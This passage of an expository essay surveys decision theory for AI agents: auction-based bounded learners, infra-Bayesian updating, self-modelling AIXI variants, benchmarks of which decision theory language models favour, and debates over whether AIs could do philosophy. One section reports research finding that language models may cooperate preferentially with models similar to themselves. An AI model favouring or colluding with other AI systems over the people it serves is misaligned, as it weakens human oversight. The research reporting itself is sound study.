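These learners need to face the same problem repeatedly. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a learner that faces a series of decision problems which may all be different. It consults a large collection of programs, called hypotheses. For each problem, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward between 0 and 1.

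The learner holds an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The learner follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the resulting reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which limits how much the learner can lose by retrying discredited hypotheses.

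In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is infallible, the transparent box holds 0.1, and the opaque box holds either 0.9 or nothing. One hypothesis recommends two-boxing and promises 1, on the grounds that two-boxing collects both amounts. Another recommends one-boxing and promises 0.9. When the two-boxing hypothesis has enough money, it wins the auction, pays 1, and gets back 0.1. After a few such losses it can seldom afford to bid. The one-boxing hypothesis pays 0.9 and receives 0.9, so it can keep winning, and the learner one-boxes almost every time.

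The auction is one way to satisfy a more general criterion with two parts. First, the learner must not expect more reward than it gets, on average and in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the learner expects, the learner must keep testing it, and may continue to reject it only if its predictions exceed the rewards in those tests by an ever-growing total.

The criterion guarantees that if the learner can easily identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, it will come to earn at least that much on average. This protects it from Dutch books in the long run. It also learns to value unpredictable calculations sensibly. For example, if it can choose between a payoff equal to a remote binary digit of π and a sure 0.6, it learns to take the 0.6, provided that nobody with its computing power can predict the digits better than chance.

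The learner never needs to know what reward a rejected option would have given, so it avoids the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent keeps taking a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill. If the learner kept taking the $5, a hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 would keep promising $10, which is more than the learner's estimate. The learner would then have to try the recommendation, and would find that the promise was true.

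Oesterheld and colleagues note that their learners generally choose what EDT recommends in Newcomb-like problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of them can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also learn almost any other pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone. If mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each learner and mutual defection is worth 1, the theory guarantees each only 1.

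Because the criterion concerns reward in the current round, these learners also refuse in the counterfactual mugging if they choose after seeing the coin. At that point, a hypothesis can accurately promise $0 for refusing but only a $100 loss for paying. If the designer instead asks for a policy before each toss, the accurate promises are $0 for refusing and an average of $4,950 for paying, so the learner comes to pay.

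All the guarantees apply in the limit, and they assume that the learner survives its tests. A learner that considers every hypothesis that can be run within some limit on computing time must also exceed that limit itself. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give the learner coherent beliefs, as logical induction does, and whether the theory could help build better practical systems.

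### Keeping the value of what did not happen

A learner could also change how it updates. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor introduced in 2020, is a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world exactly. Where such an agent has no basis for assigning a probability, it keeps a set of hypotheses instead and chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable one.

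Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how this agent updates. Each hypothesis assigns a policy the value

λE[U] + b

where λ is a weight and b an offset. When an observation rules out some branches, a Bayesian drops them. An infra-Bayesian agent adds what they were worth to b, so that its later choices agree with its original evaluation.

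In the mugging, suppose the agent has two hypotheses, that Omega expects it to pay and that Omega expects it to refuse, and disregards any hypothesis that its own policy has some chance of refuting. After tails, λ is 0.5 under both hypotheses. The offset b is $5,000 if Omega expects payment, from the 50% chance of $10,000 on heads, and $0 if Omega expects refusal. Paying would refute the second hypothesis, so the agent uses only the first to value paying, at 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = $4,950. Refusing would refute the first, so the agent values refusing at $0. It therefore pays, even though it has updated on tails. With only one precise hypothesis, the offset would be the same for both actions, and the agent would choose as a Bayesian does.

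This works only if the agent has some chance of refuting each false prediction. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and an infallible predictor, the second box is empty if the predictor expects two-boxing. The agent then never sees a full second box, so it can't refute the hypothesis that it would take both boxes if the second were full. In the worst case, its willingness to one-box gains it nothing. The difficulty would disappear if the predictor occasionally filled the box by mistake.

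Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. The researchers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the prediction depends on its policy, so there was nothing for it to learn. The experiment shows that an agent that compares policies can use this information, but not whether an agent could learn it by itself.

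They also tested learning, in a game where the better of two options sometimes carried a risk of disaster. When almost all the worlds were dangerous, a Bayesian learner that initially gave only a 1% probability to its world being dangerous met disaster in 65% of runs, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian learner. When almost all the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian learner lost far more through its caution than a Bayesian with an accurate prior did. Preparing for the worst hypothesis is a substantive choice that the designer makes for the agent.

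### Agents that model themselves

An agent could also learn about itself the way it learns about everything else. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers all environments that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans accordingly. But it treats its own actions as coming from outside the world.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to programs that would have produced that action, so it reasons much like an EDT agent. It is harder to show that joint AIXI learns, because in a world where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1, there is a sequence of actions that prevents its predictions from ever settling on this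 rule. No computer could generate that sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever follow it.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a similar idea in more detail. Their agents have beliefs about "universes" that include both the agent and its environment, and they update these beliefs on their own actions as well as on what they observe. Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be in a universe where both cooperate as in one where both defect. Cooperating would show that it is in the first and defecting that it is in the second, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

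The same beliefs also support defecting. If the agent treats its action as an intervention, which gives it no evidence about its universe, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Even if experience made the agent's beliefs perfectly accurate, those beliefs would not determine which calculation it should use. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential one, partly because it opens new routes to cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. They also argue that an agent inside the universe should not model its actions as interventions from outside. That argument may be a good reason to prefer EDT, but the agent did not learn it from experience.

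The prior does link the agent's choices to those of other agents. A universe with two copies of one program takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated programs of the same length. A prior that favours simplicity therefore gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble one another. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's policy and its environment are never independent under such a prior.

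This link can also trap the agent. If it believes that any departure from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, it never departs and never finds out that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues show that beliefs of this kind can make any deterministic policy look best. The agent that avoided the right-hand road was in a similar trap.

These agents update on what they observe, so in a one-off mugging they would refuse to pay after tails. In the repeated version, an agent still unsure of its own policy might pay, because paying now would be evidence that Omega will find it willing to pay in later rounds. Once it knew its policy, it would no longer have that reason to pay. The agents are impossible to compute, and their predictions of one another agree only because they share the same idealised oracle.

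### What do language models favour?

Language models learn from text and then, usually, from further training with rewards. Their developers don't normally program a decision theory into them, so researchers have begun to test which one the models' answers fit best. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions for this purpose. The research group Epoch AI now reports results for current models on DTBench, a benchmark of handwritten multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. The score covers 407 questions that have correct answers, on which guessing would get 40%. A separate measure shows how often a model's answers match EDT on questions of attitude, where experts disagree.

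A model's attitude toward a decision theory is hard to measure. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about an Anthropic model, warns that some questions don't measure what they seem to. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a colleague's program will learn to follow CDT more than EDT, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as a CDT answer, but someone who accepted EDT could also give it.

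In the informal poll *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, the models one-boxed in Newcomb's problem and smoked in a problem with the same structure as Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case. FDT recommends both choices, CDT recommends only smoking, and EDT, on the usual reading, recommends only one-boxing. The author also asked whether the models would change their answer to Newcomb's problem if the opaque box could hold only $1,001. This is a less useful test than it looks, because with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so even EDT favours two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected value only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

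None of this shows that a model has derived a decision theory. Newcomb's problem, the smoking case and the arguments for each answer have appeared in books and on websites for decades, and a model trained on them can repeat a popular combination of answers without applying any general rule. Unfamiliar problems are a better test, though a model may solve those by applying a theory it has read about.

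Models' behaviour may be more informative than their statements. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate with each other. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, where random answers would match about 34% of the time. EDT would often recommend cooperating with a similar agent, but a model might also do so because it favours models like itself, or because people in its training text tend to cooperate with those who resemble them.

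*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a short research note, comes closest to testing whether an agent can learn a decision theory from experience. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a language model, in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Afterwards the model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory, and its answers favoured CDT more even on abstract questions. Given the work of Bell and colleagues, one would expect a shift in this direction. Defecting is the only ratifiable policy in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that uses the same policy but makes its own random draws, so a method that rewards single actions will tend to teach defection.

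Rewards can therefore change which theory a model endorses, as well as how it plays. But the rewards made Kimi favour CDT, a theory it had learned about before this training began. The training method also gave credit to individual actions. A method that selected whole policies by their average winnings would have rewarded the twins for cooperating.

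## Would good reasoners reach the same decision theory by argument?

A language model that favours one-boxing has very likely read other people's arguments for it, but the people who first proposed updateless theories had to find the arguments themselves. They compared what CDT and EDT recommend with their own judgements about cases, worked out which step produced the recommendations they disagreed with, and looked for a rule without that step. They were not following an older decision theory to its conclusion, and nobody rewarded them for paying Omega. If any careful reasoner would reach the same theory, an agent could derive UDT by argument even where self-modification and training lead to a different theory.

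Several people did reach similar ideas. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", which means carrying out an earlier plan even when one's later preferences favour dropping it. Gauthier, Dai and Meacham made related proposals over the next twenty years. But philosophers have had decades to examine resolute choice, and most seem to regard it as irrational. The argument persuades only some of the people who understand it, which is some evidence against the view that intelligence alone would settle the matter.

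### Would a self-improving system repair its own theory?

The early researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, expected the first self-improving AI to start with many flawed parts and replace them over time. Why should its decision theory be an exception?

One answer is that an agent could settle on any of several decision theories, including Son-of-CDT. As with goals, people who want a system to have a particular theory may have to supply part of it. This answer is right about an agent that judges alternative theories by its current one, but the researchers had treated the choice of theory as an open question.

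Others go further and compare decision theories to values. Intelligence helps an agent learn what the world is like, but two very intelligent agents may still want different things, and on this view they may also have different decision theories and different basic priors. Critics find this hard to believe, because a more intelligent agent seems bound to discover that it should cooperate with exact copies of itself. Defenders can accept most of that, since a CDT agent will arrange to cooperate with copies whose choices depend causally on its arrangement. But it will not do so with a twin so far away that no signal could ever reach it.

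A position between these two is that decision theories converge within classes, as priors do. Suppose one agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a coin has two heads, another thinks there is a 90% chance, and both otherwise expect a fair coin. After ten heads in a row, the first agent's probability is 99.1% and the second's is 99.99%. An agent that started at zero stays at zero, so it belongs to a different class. Decision theories may also fall into a few such classes, with nearly all actual minds in one of them, but the person who suggested this wasn't confident and said the question hadn't been studied.

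The comparison with priors is incomplete because nobody has identified a process that would bring agents with different decision theories into agreement. We know that agents with different priors converge because they see the same tosses and apply the same rule, and we know which agents' beliefs the tosses can't change. More experience of Newcomb's problem will not make decision theories converge, since a CDT agent can agree that one-boxers get rich and still see no reason to leave the $1,000.

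Dai thinks the system should solve decision theory by doing good philosophy, which he distinguishes from reasoning through its current theory. He has suggested that it should put almost no superhuman effort into anything else until it concludes through that philosophy that it should, because any theory people give it may have flaws that others could exploit. This requires a system that can be persuaded by arguments. In an early essay, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai observed that a utility maximiser would not try to answer certain "ought" questions, or be persuaded by anyone else's answers. A pure CDT maximiser could use the case for UDT to predict what UDT's followers would do, while a person reading the same case can conclude that she has been choosing badly. Her ability to do this goes beyond expected utility maximisation, so designers have to build it into the system or hope that it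 develops.

### Where the arguments begin

Some people think the arguments for theories such as FDT and UDT are so good that smarter minds will come to accept them, much as they accept the theory of evolution. In early 2026 Dai called this view "way overconfident", although UDT is his own proposal. People who like FDT or UDT, he wrote, are a bubble inside analytic philosophy, which is itself a bubble inside the small group of people who care about philosophy. They also disagree about what their theories imply, for example about whether rewarding people after the fact for something they do only once gives them any incentive to do it. Dai argued that even if CDT is wrong, the correct theory might imply that such rewards have practically no effect on present-day humans, and he saw no way to rule this out with confidence.

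The disagreement starts with what an agent is. UDT and FDT treat the agent as an algorithm that may run in many places, so its choice determines all the copies' actions and all the predictions. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni asks what justifies this view. He argues that wanting to cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't justify it, because an agent that considers itself a single physical object can cooperate for EDT's reasons. Algorithms seem to him to be abstractions we use to describe physical processes. When someone told him that the algorithmic view is merely more general, since algorithms can simulate anything physical, he replied that "I am the algorithm and not just this instance of it" is a further, substantive claim.

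Dai gave a practical reason for the algorithmic picture. An AI that knows its own source code S could define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". It could not do this for itself as a physical system, because even a superintelligence can't know its own exact physical state. Dai admitted that the definition leaves out humans, who don't know their own source code, which makes him somewhat suspicious of the whole approach. DiGiovanni thinks "decision" may just be a vague concept that we still want to reason about. He would ask what to expect given everything he knows, including that his brain goes through the process he calls "deciding to do X".

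Dai and DiGiovanni each have a reasonable starting point, and neither has made a logical mistake. An argument for UDT that starts from "you are an algorithm" will persuade Dai, with reservations, but not DiGiovanni. Arguments from cases have the same problem. Defenders of FDT often say its verdicts are intuitively compelling, but DiGiovanni finds them much less obvious because the cases are so unlike anything in ordinary life.

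*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a case where intuitions are especially strong. You are the last person in the universe, no one will ever predict you again, and you must take one of two boxes. Omega, whose predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put a bomb in the Left box if it predicted that you would take the Right one, and you know the bomb is there. FDT recommends Left, even though taking Left means burning to death slowly and taking Right only leaves you with some cleaning to do.

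Suppose the cleaning counts as a loss of 1 and death as a loss of D. In advance, a policy of taking Left has an expected loss of D × 10⁻²⁴, because Omega almost always foresees the choice and leaves out the bomb. A policy of taking Right has a loss of 1, so the Left policy is better unless death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. Once the bomb is in the box, taking Left means a loss of D and taking Right a loss of 1. Nobody disputes either calculation, but the two sides split the same way they did over Schwarz's blackmailer.

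Schwarz works on decision theory himself, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he praises many of Yudkowsky's essays while rejecting the theory, so their disagreement probably isn't due to a misunderstanding. An agent trained mostly on academic philosophy might be more likely to agree with Schwarz than one trained mostly on LessWrong.

### Could a machine do the philosophy?

In 2012 Yudkowsky argued against asking a machine to settle such questions. Philosophical problems, he wrote, are hard because we don't know what procedure would output the right answer, unlike problems that are hard only because they take a lot of calculation. Anyone who had the procedure could probably finish the job with fairly little computing power. His example was a program that needs a thousand CPU-years to solve the problem of free will. If its author can't say what makes an answer correct, we have little reason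 to trust the program's answer. Yudkowsky considered such a program possible but improbable, and "definitely very unreliable".

Yudkowsky and Dai had disagreed about this before. In an early discussion of UDT, Dai said that an AI ought to be able to come up with these ideas by itself. He thought that finding the algorithm people use to solve such problems might matter more than finding a reflectively consistent decision theory, since an AI without that algorithm could be stuck with its makers' mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that Dai had found the decision theory long before he had found the algorithm for finding decision theories, and thought this was because the algorithm is much harder to find.

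Dai later compared the problem to factoring a large number, where looking for a good method is far easier than searching for the factors by hand. He uses "metaphilosophy" for the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. A solution to metaphilosophy would also yield a decision theory, so one could call it a solution to decision theory. Dai accepts this but thinks people are more likely to solve decision theory by working on metaphilosophy.

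He has described two ways to build a system that does philosophy. Its designers could understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm, or they could have the system use human philosophers' minds as a black box, without understanding what those philosophers do. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against anyone who claims to have written such an algorithm but can't solve the problems it is meant to solve. It is weaker against the black box, because people can have abilities they can't describe. People could recognise faces, for example, long before anyone could specify a procedure for doing so. But a system that copies philosophers also copies their disagreements. If it consulted both Schwarz and Yudkowsky about the bomb, it would still need a way to choose between them.

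Dai prefers to work on philosophical method mainly because he thinks mistakes in it are more likely to be corrected. We can't be sure that we have found every flaw in a decision theory or a philosophical method, so we have to rely on the remaining flaws being corrected later. He calls the set of starting points from which correction leads to the right answer a "basin of attraction", and he guesses that correct philosophical method has a larger basin than correct decision theory. His evidence is that humans clearly don't use a decision theory from which they would modify themselves into the correct one, but their way of doing philosophy may well be good enough to improve itself.

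This guess is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. We can predict that a CDT agent will settle on the wrong rule at 7am, but no one can predict what human philosophy will settle on, and its record can be read in two ways. Philosophers did notice problems with causal and evidential decision theory, which suggests that their method corrects errors. But they have also argued about free will for more than two thousand years without settling it. Dai himself has pointed out that the people who came up with utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction all missed problems that others found later. He asks how the inventors of the next such idea could ever be confident that it needed no further correction.

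Dai also sees a serious risk that an AI would do the philosophy badly. He worries less that it would pick CDT than that it would make a subtler error. For example, it might simulate another agent for too long while thinking and so give that agent a reason to hold out for a better deal, which is one way to lose a commitment race. If he is right, the system can't safely postpone every decision until it has worked out its decision theory, because it has to decide how to think in the meantime.

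### Deferring to an idealised judge

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a post by Paul Christiano, proposes that an AI could leave the question open and still act sensibly. Christiano begins with a way of defining what he wants without stating it. Let U(w) be how good he would judge a possible world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection. A powerful AI could then choose the action a with the highest value of

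E[U(w) | do(a)]

But this formula needs an interpretation of "do(a)", which is exactly where CDT, EDT and UDT disagree, and it needs a probability for each world. So Christiano moves the judgement from worlds to actions. Let U′(a) be how good he would judge the action a to be, after the same reflection. The AI now picks the action with the highest value of

E[U′(a)]

To judge the actions, the idealised reflection has to work out the correct decision theory and prior, but the AI only has to estimate what the verdict would be.

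Suppose an AI in Newcomb's problem doesn't know which verdict the reflection would lead to. It assigns a 10% chance to a verdict that follows EDT and a 90% chance to one that follows CDT and treats the opaque box as equally likely to be full or empty.

| Verdict of the reflection | Probability | Score for one-boxing | Score for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 10% | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| CDT | 90% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
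| Average | | 549,000 | 452,000 |

The AI thinks CDT is probably right but still takes one box, because taking two would lose much more according to EDT than taking one would lose according to CDT. This seems a sensible way to hedge, but it assumes that a point on EDT's scale is worth the same as a point on CDT's. Someone who rejected that assumption could get the opposite answer from the same probabilities.

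Christiano raises several difficulties with his own proposal. A successful AI must still predict the consequences of its actions, so the proposal removes the need to commit to a philosophical account of that prediction, but none of the computational work. The imagined reflection must also be able to understand the consequences of actions. He thinks this is a reasonable requirement, because the reflection needs to be only as wise as the AI, and anyone who would trust it with the whole future should trust it with that. He worries more about the AI's internal workings. A real system won't score every action and take the best. It will have to think about how to think, and a powerful system may work well only if all of its parts serve a single goal of the form "maximise E[U(w)]". Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, but he isn't convinced that people can't delegate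 the subject to an AI.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a similar idea, in which the agent defers to what an idealised reflection would conclude. Any such plan already requires a decision theory, because "choose the action with the highest expected score" is a rule for choosing, and so is the averaging in the table. But the rule assumes little. U′(a) is a fact about a hypothetical judgement, and taking the action does not change it. A CDT agent and an EDT agent with the same beliefs would therefore mostly estimate the same scores, unless the EDT agent treated its own choice as evidence about what the reflection would favour.

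The rule is much less neutral about what the AI does before it has a good estimate. The AI must choose how long to think, which arguments to look at first, and whether to make a commitment today that may be unavailable tomorrow. It can try to work out what the idealised reflection would recommend for each choice, but that takes further thought. Someone also has to specify the idealised reflection. Schwarz's might end in two-boxing and Yudkowsky's in one-boxing, in which case choosing whose reflection to use would settle the decision theory.

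In a more modest version, the AI would only have to avoid acts that depend on decision theories that people might reject on reflection, and help people sort out the problem. It would mostly be waiting for a decision theory rather than deriving one.

### Deciding how to decide

Each of these plans leads to a regress. To choose an act, an agent needs a method of choosing. To choose that method, it needs a method for choosing methods, and so on. Suppose that guessing earns $90 on average, and that careful calculation earns $100 but takes $5 worth of time, so the agent should calculate. Comparing the two methods also takes time, say $1 worth, and so does working out whether the comparison is worth making. If the agent had to finish each higher-level choice before starting the one below it, it would never act.

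The economist Barton Lipman analysed this regress in his 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to ...*. His agent is unsure what its options will lead to because it hasn't done all the relevant reasoning, and doing more reasoning is one of its options. Each further level of choice enlarges the description of the agent's problem. Lipman found conditions under which the enlargements have a fixed point, a description so complete that another level would add nothing. We can then treat the agent as making a single choice about what to do and how much to think, and that choice is the best by its own judgment.

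So an agent with limited powers of reasoning can have a well-defined best choice, and the regress alone doesn't show that deciding how to decide is incoherent. But the fixed point depends on how the agent ranks its options, and Lipman takes that ranking as given at every level. A CDT agent would rank methods of choosing by their causal effects, and an EDT agent by what adopting them would indicate. Each could reach a fixed point, and the two could differ, as they did at 7am. An agent that always took the alphabetically first option would reach its own fixed point at once. Even when a fixed point exists, an agent with little time may not be able to find it.

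In practice people stop the regress with something they did not choose, such as a habit, an intuition or a sense that an argument has gone on long enough. They can later question any of these using the others. This is probably how McClennen, Dai and the rest arrived at their views, and it works without a first principle. It also gives no reason to expect that reasoners with different habits and intuitions would reach the same decision theory.

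### Can anyone check the answer?

Mathematicians also start with different habits and intuitions, but they agree about what follows from what because they can check a proof no matter who or what found it. The same is true of Dai's example of factoring, since anyone can multiply the factors to check that they give the original number. If we could check a decision theory this way, it wouldn't matter much whether the system that produced it had reasoned as we do.

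Much of decision theory can be checked by proof. No one doubts that paying in the counterfactual mugging is worth $4,950 under the prior, or that policy fairness implies that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Such a proof shows that anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject at least one premise, but it doesn't show which one.

An argument by the philosopher Adam Elga is a good example. Suppose you have no precise probability for rain, and someone offers you two bets in turn. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both earns a certain $5. But your beliefs are too vague to require you to accept either bet, so you may reject both and forgo the sure gain. Elga concludes that a rational person must have precise probabilities. DiGiovanni accepts the same arithmetic but concludes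 that you should keep your vague beliefs, which he holds for other reasons, and bind yourself to accept the second bet after rejecting the first.

A defender of UDT might reply that we can test decision theories by how well their followers do. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* explains why this test does not settle much. A physical agent's program and the laws of physics determine what it does, so to compare theories we must imagine that something had been different, and the ranking depends heavily on what we vary. We could vary the agent's act in the present situation or its program from the beginning, and Schwarz and FDT's defenders disagreed over roughly this choice. Both rankings could be right, but an agent facing Omega with no commitment in place still has to choose what to do.

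A case from Dai's 2023 list of open problems shows how hard the test can be to apply. In a population of 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents, random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and nobody can tell who is who. As before, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If the UDT agents all cooperate, each averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and if they all defect each gets 1, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Because the CDT agents end up richer, anyone persuaded by "Why ain'cha rich?" would have to explain why it doesn't count here. One could answer that a population made up only of CDT agents would earn 1 each, but that changes the test from comparing agents within a population to comparing whole populations.

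Another of the seven entries on Dai's list is the difficulty of applying UDT to humans, and another concerns values that refer to oneself. Suppose someone who wants money for herself is about to be copied. She may not care beforehand which copy gets $100, but afterwards each copy wants it. UDT avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's goals rank whole worlds without reference to "me", but most people's goals aren't like that. Dai also lists logical counterfactuals and commitment races. He wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track.

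This is evidence about convergence because the person who wrote it had found the argument for UDT, kept reasoning, and become more puzzled by the subject rather than more certain of the theory. He could still be right that decision theory is in better shape than most of philosophy. In 2019 he called it relatively tractable, because a proposal has to solve so many problems at once that people can tell when one is clearly an improvement. The move from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1 was such an improvement, and no one defends pressing the red button. He added that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against the field's tractability.

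If an AI did the work, people would still need a way to check it. A 2026 podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought discusses whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level. They could look for agreement among several systems, but the systems might agree because they were trained on the same books. They could also ask the system to evaluate its own reasoning, but the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that this works well enough.

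In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Moorhouse and Dai discuss whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the systems' wisdom will lag behind their ability in mathematics and science. Dai's other recent writing is not optimistic. Dai thinks the problems of reflecting on values require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone eventually agrees with it. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai estimates that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, based on the pace of comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.
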